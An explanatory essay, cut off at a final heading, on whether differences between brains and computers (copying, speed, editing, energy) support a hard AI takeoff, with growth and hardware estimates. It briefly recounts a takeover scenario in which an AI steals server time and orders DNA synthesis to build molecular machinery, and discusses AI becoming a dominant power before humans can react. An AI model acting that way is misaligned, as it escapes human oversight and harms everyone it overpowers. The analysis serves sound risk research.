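# Differences between brains and computers as arguments for a hard AI takeoff, and what growth data can say about them

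## The argument and its terms

A hard takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level artificial intelligence (AI) to AI far beyond human control or competition that happens too fast for people to respond. Writers on the subject usually put its length at days to months. Nobody has observed a hard takeoff, so the case for expecting one rests on arguments, some of which describe a scenario.

A scenario argument describes an imagined course of events. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketched a well-known one in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). An AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on large server clusters, until it is clever enough to predict how proteins fold. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make peptides to order, and uses the products to build molecular machinery and then much faster processors.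 A critic can attack any step in such a story. Predicting how proteins fold, for instance, turned out not to need general intelligence. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AlphaFold, a system built for that one domain, is superhuman in it. Yudkowsky seems to have expected this sort of objection, since he labels the "Argument" and the "Scenario" separately and warns that any concrete story brings in many extra assumptions.

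A difference argument starts from a property that computers have and brains lack, and it doesn't depend on a particular story of how a takeoff would unfold. The standard example is copying. Sotala (2012) observes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that each new person needs nine months of gestation and then close to two or even three decades before doing productive work. Anyone with suitable hardware can duplicate a trained program, including its skills and memories, whether or not molecular machinery proves feasible. Such a property doesn't by itself establish a rate of progress, and most of the disagreement concerns the steps needed to get from one to the other.

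### Origins

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known early version of the argument in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines, which would design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Twenty years later, Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) added copying and a calculation of growth. Training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but training the next would cost very little because its owners could copy the first machine's memory. Solomonoff then supposed that computing costs fall faster when more computer scientists, human or artificial, work on them. Under this assumption, once $100 million could buy machines equal to the whole computer science community, spending $10 million a year would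 make that community infinitely large in about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and claimed only a hundredfold expansion.

The first long public debate over the argument took place in late 2008, in blog posts collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Robin Hanson, an economist, opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that improves its own tools in private until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He compared UberTool to Douglas Engelbart's team, which built computer tools partly to build better tools. The team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968 and had lost most of its funding by the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky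 put more weight on how strongly a competitor's output feeds back into the competitor itself, and in Engelbart's case that feedback was not very strong.

In a 2012 survey, Sotala sorted the advantages of digital minds into categories. In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky recast the problem as one of returns, meaning how much thinking ability is gained when a given amount of thinking is used to improve the thinker. Nick Bostrom then gave the argument its most detailed and influential form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

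### What counts as a hard takeoff

People who argue about takeoff often mean different things by it. Matthew Barnett's catalogue, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, lists more than a dozen usages. Bostrom measured the clock time between a system of roughly human level and one vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity. On that scale a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, preferred an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Sotala defined a hard takeoff as one in which the AI becomes a dominant power before humans have time to react properly. This outcome is what people worry about, and clock time is only a rough proxy for it because some institutions react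 faster than others. A company could switch off its own servers well within three months, which is little time for a legislature to act.

Progress can also be fast without being discontinuous. The researcher Katja Grace uses "discontinuity" to mean an advance substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress it equals. AI could go from human level to far beyond it within weeks while still following a single, smoothly steepening curve. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, the familiar argument from self-improvement gives reason to expect very rapid progress once AI exceeds people in every relevant ability, but not a discontinuity. That requires the further claim that self-improvement goes from impossible to possible at some threshold.

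*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) distinguishes the arrival of human-level AI from what follows it. Garfinkel calls a jump from AI of little consequence to human-level AI "sudden emergence". "Explosive aftermath" means very fast progress once human-level AI exists, whether or not it arrived suddenly. People use "hard takeoff" for either, often without saying which, as Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* notes. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel said that writers had discussed the aftermath at length but had mostly taken the sudden arrival for granted.

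Difference arguments mainly support an explosive aftermath. Copying, accelerating or editing a mind multiplies what it can already do, but tells us little about how abruptly the first capable mind appears. A partial exception is Yudkowsky's suggestion, in the 2008 post *Hard takeoff*, that computers had advanced so far beyond AI theory that getting the theory right might produce a sudden jump. Someone who expects an explosive aftermath can therefore accept most evidence against sudden emergence. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that single advances worth more than about ten years of past progress are rare in technology, and that the arguments for treating AI as an exception are uncompelling, though "not decisively so".

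But the two hypotheses are not fully independent. Garfinkel describes a gradual path in which the first system able to do everything a person can do appears among many others that already outperform people at most tasks. Some of those systems would presumably be doing AI research. Part of the speed-up would then come before human-level AI, over a period in which people could see it happening and prepare, so less of it would come afterwards.

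### Training, running and speed

Current AI models can be copied without being trained again. During training, a computer processes very large amounts of text or other data and gradually adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the model means using the finished weights to compute a response to new input. Each copy needs its own share of hardware while it runs, so the stock of computers limits the number of copies. If that stock is much larger than the first capable AI needs, a situation called a hardware overhang, many copies or faster ones can run straight away.

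Extra hardware can add thinking in parallel, by running many copies of a mind side by side, or in series, by making a single mind faster. Serial speed is the number of steps a single mind can complete in a given time when each step depends on the one before. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a saying from software developers: "Nine women can't have a baby in one month." Sotala gives the formal version, Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a task can be split among *n* processors, the task runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as on one. If nine tenths of the task can be split, a thousand processors make it just under ten times as fast, and adding more processors can't raise the speedup above ten.

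Sotala adds a qualification from the computer scientist John Gustafson that, in practice, people use additional processors to take on larger problems, while the part that cannot be split stays about the same size. A thousand copied researchers could therefore explore a thousand ideas at once, but would gain little on a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last result. A faster mind would speed up both kinds of work, at least where thinking takes most of the time. This is why Yudkowsky expected more from faster minds than from a larger number of them.

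### The premises

Written out step by step, the difference argument runs as follows.

1. Computers have properties that brains lack: people can copy a trained mind, run it faster and edit it.
2. AI takes over the work of improving AI.
3. The properties in premise 1 then multiply that research.
4. Rising difficulty and bottlenecks do not cancel the gain.

If all four premises hold, AI progress accelerates once AI does the research. A hard takeoff also requires that acceleration to be too fast for humans to respond. The fourth premise holds only if the gain is still very large after difficulty and bottlenecks have reduced it.

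The first premise is widely accepted. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, treat lossless copying and adjustable speed as plain consequences of running on digital computers. Hanson also accepts copying, and calculated that if firms could turn hardware into skilled workers by copying software emulations of human brains, the world economy might double in between a month and a year, compared with roughly fifteen years now. But the premise is compatible with several quite different futures, and Hanson rejects a hard takeoff because growth would spread across many competing projects and no single one would outstrip the rest of the world.

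The dispute over the second is mostly about timing. Garfinkel points out that applied research consists of many tasks. Making better chips, for example, involves designing them, building factories, obtaining materials and many other jobs. AI may take these over a few at a time, so there may be no particular year in which research becomes automated. Genewein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the automation of AI research had only just begun.

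Critics of the third premise object that research takes more than thinking. Readers of *Hard takeoff* told Yudkowsky that an AI would still have to test its hypotheses in the world and would depend for some time on people to build its parts. Sotala likewise says that the time needed to build new computers could slow a takeoff. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster can't necessarily get a factory built a thousand times faster. How much this matters depends on how much of AI research is thinking and how much is waiting, which is an empirical question.

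The fourth premise is the hardest to settle. In one version of the sceptical argument, which Yudkowsky wrote out in 2013, most problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step of improvement, so an AI investing in itself soon runs out of worthwhile gains. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between an accelerating process and a decelerating one, whose outcome depends on a difference between growth rates that is hard to measure reliably early on. Yudkowsky's 2008 answer was that a process feeding on its own output should either peter out or explode, and that only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" would produce something in between. One reader objected that in the simplest equation for self-feeding growth, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, the rate *m* can take any value, and no value separates slow growth from fast.

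The reader has a point, and one of Yudkowsky's illustrations strengthens it. In the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron gave rise on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released almost immediately, had been enough on their own to reach 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows that a self-sustaining loop can run at very different speeds depending on the delays inside it. In AI research, the delays would include training runs, experiments and building chip factories. Uranium is a poor model of research, though, and Yudkowsky disclaimed any argument by analogy.

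### The claim about growth data

Proponents of the difference argument often also claim that growth-trend data cannot be used to assess it. This second claim could be false even if the argument is sound. Growth-trend data are measurements over time, such as world output, transistor counts or AI test scores, that forecasters extend into the future. Human brains, whose design hardly changed, produced the historical trends. Proponents say these trends will no longer apply once the researchers themselves run on computers. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, "Our present life is no good indicator of things to come."

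The 2013 report illustrates the point with a conversation in which Yudkowsky asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The chart showed the doubling continuing at the same pace past the point where a thousand dollars would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why engineers with so much more brainpower would need just as long for each doubling. Economists call this type of objection the Lucas critique. Hanson, by contrast, advised distrusting theories invented for the distant future until they have proved useful on cases where data exist.

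The claim has a strong form, that the data are irrelevant to the argument, and a weak form, that they do not settle the main quantities. The strong form seems wrong, and Yudkowsky does not hold it. In the 2013 report, he asks each side to state which growth curves its theory implies for the past, so that history can rule some theories out. He also argues from past data that anyone who thinks rising difficulty would stop AI researchers has to explain how human engineers kept computers improving exponentially. If that inference is any good, the data are relevant to the fourth premise.

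The weak form is easier to defend. The historical record shows what researchers achieved at human speed and in human numbers, but nobody directly measured how difficult their problems were. Different combinations of difficulty and effort could have produced the same growth curve, with different implications for researchers who think a thousand times faster. The record can rule out some of these combinations and still leave a wide range.

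The strong form is also hard to hold consistently, because calculations that favour a hard takeoff tend to use the same data. Yudkowsky's deliberately naive extrapolation, for example, takes from Moore's law the assumption that computing speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers. If the researchers instead run on the computers they improve, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months.

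## Physics and neuroscience: how brains and computers differ

Nobody can yet observe a hard takeoff, but neuroscientists can measure how often neurons fire, and engineers can time how fast a chip multiplies two matrices. These measurements bear mostly on the first premise of the difference argument, that computers have useful properties that brains lack. They also bear on the fourth, because they help show how much a research project that includes other kinds of work could speed up if the thinking were faster.

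### The lists of advantages

Several writers have listed what a mind would gain by running on a computer. Sotala gives the longest list, in four groups: hardware, self-improvement, cooperation and freedom from human handicaps. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, gives a shorter one in reply to Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who doubts that AI progress will accelerate out of control. Genewein and colleagues include only properties that become more valuable as computers become more powerful. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* divides a similar list into hardware and software.

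| Property | Sotala | Yampolskiy | Genewein and colleagues | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking faster | Yes | Yes | Yes | Faster hardware |
| Larger memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | More hardware |
| Copying a whole mind, memories included | Yes | Yes | Yes | More hardware |
| Moving to a different computer | Yes | No | Yes | Another suitable computer |
| Considering more things at once | Yes | Yes | Yes | More hardware, and software able to use it |
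| Faster communication | Yes | Yes | Yes | More hardware and, in part, a modifiable mind |
| Sharing skills, concepts or experience directly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minds with compatible internals |
| Editing its own algorithms | Yes | Yes | No | A mind that it can understand and modify |
| New mental modules or senses | Yes | Yes | No | A modifiable mind |
| Fewer biases in reasoning | Yes | Yes | No | A modifiable mind, or a design without the biases |
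| Working without fatigue | Yes | Yes | No | A suitable design |
| Perfect cooperation between copies | Yes | No | No | Copies that share goals and lack self-interest |

The lists all include speed, memory, communication and copying. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yampolskiy cites Sotala's paper as a source. The main difference is that Genewein and colleagues leave out editing, probably because buying more computers doesn't by itself make a mind easier to edit. They treat self-improvement separately, as one possible route to superintelligence.

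Only the properties in the first four rows depend on hardware alone. The evidence is also strongest for these, because existing AI systems have them to some degree. Genewein and colleagues note that language models can take in several books within seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. Most of the remaining properties depend on how well somebody, perhaps the AI itself, understands the inner workings of the mind in question, and we can learn little about that from physics.

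### Neurons and processors

A neuron signals to other neurons by firing, or sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike along a fibre called an axon. Yudkowsky gives a rate of about a hundred spikes a second, and notes that a neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover after each one. Most neurons fire much less often. AI Impacts estimates that the average neuron in the human brain fires between 0.1 and 2 times a second, and a separate estimate based on the cortex's energy use is about 0.16. A source quoted in AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* gives a range of under 1 to about 200 for a typical neuron. The figures of 100 or 200 used in arguments about takeoff therefore describe a busy neuron, which makes them suitable for estimating the fastest chain of steps a brain could manage but poor for estimating the activity of the whole brain.

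Signals also travel slowly in brains. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at roughly 100 metres a second, and many are far slower. Light travels 300 kilometres in the millisecond that a fast impulse takes to cross ten centimetres of brain. A computer can therefore be much larger than a brain and still keep its parts synchronised.

The firing rate of neurons limits how many steps a brain can take one after another. Yudkowsky cites the "hundred-step rule" from neuroscience. If a person recognises a face in about a second, the brain can't have used more than about a hundred steps in sequence, although billions of neurons may have worked on each. Computers can take far more steps in sequence. A conversation with one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years would contain about 10<sup>12</sup> remarks, while an ordinary processor from 2013 performs about 10<sup>14</sup> sequential operations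 in a day.

The most quoted calculation about speed comes from the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, in which Yudkowsky compared a laptop running at two billion cycles a second with a brain running at about two hundred. The ratio is ten million, but Yudkowsky used only a million. A year has about 31 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than a human's would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, and 2,400 years of thinking, the time since Socrates, in less than a day.

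The arithmetic for a single year is sound, but Yudkowsky made it conditional on someone finding software that lets the laptop do what a brain does, only a million times faster. We can't infer from the clock rate that such software exists.

The gap in serial speed has also stopped widening. Yudkowsky observed in 2013 that serial speeds had hardly risen since about 2004, because chipmakers were adding parallel processors instead of making each one much faster. This weakens the naive extrapolation in which computing speed doubles every 18 months and the researchers speed up with it. Yudkowsky had stopped relying on that extrapolation by then. He thought hardware speed was unlikely to be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, and that better algorithms were a more likely source of growth.

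### Why clock rate is not speed of thought

A spike and a clock cycle involve very different amounts of computation. A neuron has about a thousand synapses, the junctions at which it passes signals to other neurons, and each synapse changes the strength of the signal. A computer imitating one spike would need at least a thousand arithmetic operations, each using many transistors. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *True sources of disagreement* added that neurons store their memory where they use it, while a processor has to fetch most of its data from elsewhere. The commenter also suggested that each neuron might be better thought of as a small computer that uses spikes to send messages to others. If so, the firing rate measures how often neurons communicate rather than how fast they compute.

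A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the computer must run all the model's layers in sequence to produce each token. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates how long this takes for a typical large model, which has about 100 layers with at least two matrix multiplications in each. Each multiplication has to wait for the one before, and one big enough to keep the chip busy takes at least 100 microseconds or so. Two hundred of them take 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 tokens a second.

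A processor running at two billion cycles a second completes 40 million cycles in those 20 milliseconds. If we count cycles, the computer is ten million times faster than a neuron that fires 200 times a second, but if we count matrix multiplications, of which it completes 10,000 a second, it is only 50 times faster. Neither ratio measures speed of thought, since neither a cycle nor a matrix multiplication is equivalent to a spike. The ratio changes by a factor of 200,000 depending on what counts as a step, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one choice.

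Fifty tokens a second is the speed when the operator wants to use the chips efficiently, not a physical limit. Smaller multiplications finish sooner but leave part of each chip idle. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes a related tradeoff in chip design: highly parallel circuits do more work per cycle and use less energy for that work, but they suit fewer algorithms. Someone with a fixed number of computers may therefore have to choose between running many copies of a mind at ordinary speed and running fewer copies at high speed.

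In the 1990s Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played competitively against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Yudkowsky estimates that Kasparov considered about two moves a second and Deep Blue many millions, so an enormous advantage in speed made the machine only about as strong as he was. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, played far better than Kasparov while running at 2.8 billion basic operations a second, a modest speed by supercomputer standards. Computers' speed had been valuable all along, but programmers had to learn how to use it.

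A new AI may be faster than people at some tasks and slower at others. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky says that the first such system might do arithmetic immensely faster than a person and basic scientific research a bit slower.

Walsh objects more generally that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence, since a dog that thinks a thousand times faster still won't play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog with thousands of years to practise might learn to play decently, but concedes that this is speculation until someone can test it on a simulated dog. That reply isn't very convincing. A better one is that the difference argument starts from an AI of roughly human level, so the question is what happens when a mind that can already do research thinks faster. Even a small difference in speed would matter. Sotala points out that a mind running 10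 percent faster than its rivals gains more than a month every year.

### Output speeds and human throughput

Measuring output avoids the problem of choosing a step. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates human information throughput at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist, at 120 words a minute, produces about that much. Speech at 160 words a minute, the recommended pace for English presentations, carries about 13 bits a second. To separate perception from movement, the paper also considers competitors who study a scrambled Rubik's cube for a few seconds and then solve it blindfolded.

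A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so 50 tokens a second is about 2,250 words a minute, or 14 times the narrator's speed. If the words carry as much information as spoken ones, the model produces about 180 bits a second. This is 18 times Zheng and Meister's figure for people, which is a large advantage but far less than a millionfold one.

Language models have a greater speed advantage over people in reading than in writing, a difference that a single number for "the speed of AI" hides. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs more than six hours to read a 100,000-word book, whereas language models can take in several books in seconds. This is because a model can process all the words of a text it is given in parallel, but has to write its own words one at a time.

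Even the output speeds of people and language models are hard to compare. The human figure of 10 bits a second counts only what a person expresses or acts on. A mathematician who thinks for an hour and then writes down one line has an output close to zero, but may have made substantial progress. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their token counts include working that a person would do silently. The information in a word depends on how predictable it is, so a thousand words of padding may contain less than one good sentence. Companies also serve many users from the same chips, so a data centre's total output is a poor measure of how fast any one copy of a model runs.

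A fairer comparison would time a person and an AI on the same task and require the same quality of result. Such comparisons exist for software and research tasks, and they are better evidence about speed than any estimate based on neurons and chips. However, they measure particular AI systems at particular dates, not the limits of the hardware.

### How far faster thinking speeds up research

Suppose an AI does think a thousand times faster than a human researcher. Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup from spreading work over many processors, applies here too. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. With *p* at 80 percent and *s* at 1,000, that is 1/(0.2 + 0.0008), or just under five. A ten-year project would take about two years, nearly all of it spent on building, measuring and waiting.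 Making the AI a million times faster would save only about three more days.

The result depends heavily on the share of the project's time spent thinking. If that share is 95 percent, a thousandfold increase in thinking speed makes the project about 20 times faster. If it is 99 percent, the project becomes about 91 times faster, and ten years of work would take 40 days. Speed alone could therefore compress a decade of research into the days or months of a hard takeoff only if thinking took up nearly all of the research time.

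The true share varies by field, and nobody seems to have measured it well. Yudkowsky suggests checking whether a laboratory closes at night. If it does, its instruments stand idle while the researchers sleep, so the researchers must be the slower part. He infers that most research isn't limited by equipment. High-energy physics and astronomy are exceptions, because researchers schedule every minute on an accelerator or a large telescope. He says doubling the speed of all astronomers would "just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time". Pure mathematics is at the other extreme, since almost all the work is thought.

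The test is clever but shows less than Yudkowsky needs, because it measures only which part of the work is slower now, with human researchers. Once thinking becomes a thousand times faster, a laboratory that now spends only a tenth of its time on experiments will spend nearly all of it waiting for them.

Yudkowsky anticipates part of this objection. He argues that companies have had little reason to build much faster instruments while slow human brains were using them, and that people would invest in improving instruments if they became the limiting factor. But he accepts that building sensors and robotic hands takes longer than rewriting a program, and that this delay might prevent the fastest kind of takeoff.

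Researchers who think faster might also need fewer experiments, since they could plan each one more carefully or get more out of existing data. Amdahl's law assumes that the project's mix of tasks stays the same, so it can underestimate the speedup from a mind that reorganises the work. It is hard to say in general how far thought can replace experiment. In AI research, the question is mainly how far it can replace computing, because a training run takes just as long however fast the researcher thinks.

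### What brains do better

Brains also have advantages, which the lists above mostly leave out. The clearest is low energy use. A resting adult uses roughly 100 watts, and the brain accounts for about a fifth of that, or about 20 watts. A single high-end AI chip draws several hundred watts, and a large model needs many chips. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that analog computation, which uses continuously varying signals and is part of how the brain works, could in principle use less energy than digital computation. A digital mind also has to convert signals from analog to digital and back whenever it interacts with the physical world.

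Power use matters for a takeoff mainly because of its cost. A company can buy more power than any animal could get from food, but the cost limits how many copies of an AI it can run.

People also learn to hold a conversation from far fewer words than large language models do. Someone who listened to speech at 160 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about a billion words in 20 years. Developers train large language models on trillions. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because evolution has already shaped a child's brain, and the child also learns from sight, touch and movement, with senses that take in around a billion bits a second.

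How much inefficient learning slows a takeoff depends on the subject. Where data are plentiful, a developer needs to train a system only once and can then copy it. In a new field with few observations, which is where many discoveries happen, inefficient learning could keep slowing progress.

According to Genewein and colleagues, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people benefit from communicating slowly. People can think much more than they can say. Lawrence measures this by dividing a mind's internal processing capacity by its rate of input and output, and the ratio is high for humans. Because people can exchange so little, they have to form compact ideas and detailed models of one another to plan and cooperate. A machine with fast connections has less need of such abstractions, so it may never develop them, or may develop very different and finer-grained ones.

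Genewein and colleagues answer that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, but leave open whether that is enough. Work in mathematics partly supports their answer. They mention an AI-built proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an external force added, can become infinite in a finite time. A system without a good grasp of abstract ideas probably could not have constructed it. But the system learned many of those ideas from human mathematicians, so the proof doesn't show that a machine would have formed them unaided. Lawrence's argument seems to give little reason to doubt that AI can reach human level, but more reason to doubt that much faster communication between copies has no downside.

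### How near the brain is to physical limits

If brains already computed about as efficiently as physics allows, computers could surpass them only by using more energy. In *True sources of disagreement*, Yudkowsky argued that brains are far less efficient than that. He said a neuron gives off about a million times the minimum heat for each synaptic operation, so it should be possible to run a brain a million times faster without any exotic kind of computer. A passage quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts the figure at half a million and explains that, after every spike, the brain has to pump thousands of charged particles back across the membrane of each stretch of nerve fibre.

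This minimum is the Landauer limit. Erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, or 0.018 electronvolts. A brain with 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, all active 100 times a second on 20 watts, would use about 700,000 times this much energy per synaptic event, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure. With the lower average firing rates that AI Impacts estimates, the energy per event is at least 50 times greater. These estimates attribute all of the brain's energy use to its synapses, so they overstate the energy per event, but the gap is clearly very large.

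In *Brain Efficiency* and related posts, Jacob Cannell argues that the Landauer limit is too low a minimum for a synapse, which does far more than erase one bit. He says it performs something like a multiplication on a noisy analog signal, and estimates that this takes a minimum of about 6,000 electronvolts at a precision of eight bits. That alone is over 300,000 times the Landauer limit, and would account for most of a millionfold gap. Computers and brains also spend energy on moving signals. Cannell calculates that the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt to signal at an average of 10 bits a second per fibre, and that its actual consumption is within about ten times that.

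*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies to Cannell point by point. Physics doesn't require multiplication to be analog, and the minimum energy for a digital multiplication at the same precision is less than 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell had also set the energy of a reliable bit at about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times the Landauer limit, but a suitable machine could recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving information has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and engineers already have optical links and superconductors that lose very little.

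Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which can't recover the energy, and agreed that he should say so. He added that almost nobody is working on the other kind, reversible computers, and that they may never be practical.

After this concession the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The reply is right that the brain is nowhere near the ultimate thermodynamic limits. Cannell may still be right that it is fairly close to what conventional designs can achieve for the same work, which matters more for the next few years because an AI would start out on chips that people already know how to make. Some limits in biology also depend on the material. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* explains that axons are already about as thin as they can be, because in thinner ones the random opening of channels in the membrane would set off false signals. Chips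 are made of a different material, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

Even if Cannell is entirely right about energy, the consequence for takeoff is modest, because a data centre doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on food. It can take up a field and have its own power station. One commenter made roughly this point to Cannell, arguing that an AI that can't use energy more efficiently can still use more chips. Cannell replied that making chips takes time and that factories can't raise their output a hundredfold at short notice, which is an argument about manufacturing rather than physics. Cannell expects very large changes, with growth that accelerates smoothly towards a singularity around 2048 and no sudden takeoff by a single AI.

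Sotala cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could perform at most about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. That is a thousand trillion times the 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second in the most demanding estimate Sotala cites for simulating a human brain in real time. Physics is therefore very unlikely to cap intelligence just above the human level. But we can't infer from this how quickly computers will approach the physical limit, since the limit was the same in 1950, when the fastest computers managed a few thousand operations a second.

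## Reasoning about copying

Copying is the least speculative of the differences between computers and brains, because companies already run the same model for millions of users at once. The number of copies that can run is easier to estimate than how fast an AI thinks, since it depends mostly on how much hardware exists and how much each copy uses, while estimating speed requires deciding what counts as a step of thought. Estimating what the copies would achieve is much harder.

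### Turning money into skilled workers

Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, according to 2010 figures that Sotala cites, and many professions require another decade of training. A developer pays to train an AI model only once, while society has to pay again for every new worker because each medical student, for example, has to learn anatomy from the beginning.

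In Hanson's version of the argument, copying removes a limit on investment. A firm with money to invest can buy machines within months, but it can't create skilled people to operate them. As machines accumulate faster than workers, each additional machine adds less output than the one before. If a computer can run a copy of an engineer, a firm can add an engineer almost as soon as it buys the computer, so the shortage of skilled people no longer holds investment back.

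Hanson expected wages to collapse as a result. In Sotala's summary, employers would keep copying whichever mind would do a job for the least pay until there was no more demand for that kind of worker. The wage would fall until it just covered the cost of the hardware. Each copy would be poor, although together the copies might own a great deal.

Falling wages also affect how fast such an economy can grow. Suppose the hardware for one copy costs $30,000 and the copy earns $90,000 a year after electricity. If the owners reinvested everything, the number of copies could double every four months. If competition between copies pushes earnings down to $10,000, earning back the cost of the hardware takes three years. Very fast growth therefore requires that copies keep finding valuable work as their numbers rise, and that factories make computers quickly enough, because software can be copied "almost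 at once" only onto hardware that already exists.

### How many copies could run

The computers that train a model can also run it, so their speed gives a first estimate of how many copies could run at once. Suppose a company trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so its computers perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. If the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token, generating a token takes about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations. After training, the same computers could therefore generate about 64 million tokens a second. If each copy generates 10 tokens a second as it works, they could run about 6.4 million copies at once.

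*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that assumption, ten tokens a second is close to the pace of human thought, and a 40-year career contains about 2.4 billion tokens. The operations in the training run could generate 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens, or about 200,000 careers' worth. The company can run so many copies because training takes vastly more computing than one worker's thinking does.

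The 6.4 million figure is an upper bound on how many human-equivalent workers could run at once on those computers. Chips use a smaller share of their theoretical capacity when running a model than when training it, because they spend much of their time fetching the model's weights from memory as it generates text. Epoch AI assumes that running a model uses between 5 and 30 percent of that capacity. If training used 40 percent, which is plausible, the 6.4 million falls to between 800,000 and 4.8 million.

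A model may also need more tokens than a person to do the same work. In a study by the AI testing organisation METR, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. To match one person's pace, it would have to generate 28 to 280 tokens a second rather than 10. With both corrections, the computers could run the equivalent of about 30,000 to 1.7 million people. This estimate still assumes that the company stops serving customers and running experiments, and it counts only tasks that the model can do. However, copies can work day and night, about 4.2 times the weekly hours of a full-time employee, which would raise the estimate.

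Epoch AI made a similar calculation for OpenAI's actual hardware in 2025. It estimated that GPT-5 processed about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by the 240,000 tokens a person thinks in a working day gives 80 million digital workers. Dividing it instead by the tokens GPT-5 needed for a day's worth of METR's tasks gives 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing power by an estimate of the brain's, gives only about 100,000.

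Newer estimates are larger, partly because they cover more hardware. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) considered all the AI chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027, given the projected supply of the fast memory that currently limits production. Running the most capable models continuously, those chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With the cheaper model DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could run about 1.9 billion agents at once, which would match the hours of 8 billion workers. These figures count hours without adjusting for the quality or speed of the work, so they aren't directly comparable with the estimate of 7 million.

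The capacity to run AI agents is also growing faster than raw computing capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li reported that agent capacity had grown 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. At 4.6-fold a year, the number of agents the world can run doubles about every five and a half months.

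No human workforce has ever grown nearly that fast. But this is still slow compared with a hard takeoff lasting days or months, so the copying argument for a hard takeoff depends mainly on the jump that could happen when a newly capable AI spreads to existing computers. The size of that jump is very uncertain. *Counting AGIs* points out that if human-level AI is expensive to run, the world would look almost the same just after it arrives, but a hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce.

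### Other software can be copied too

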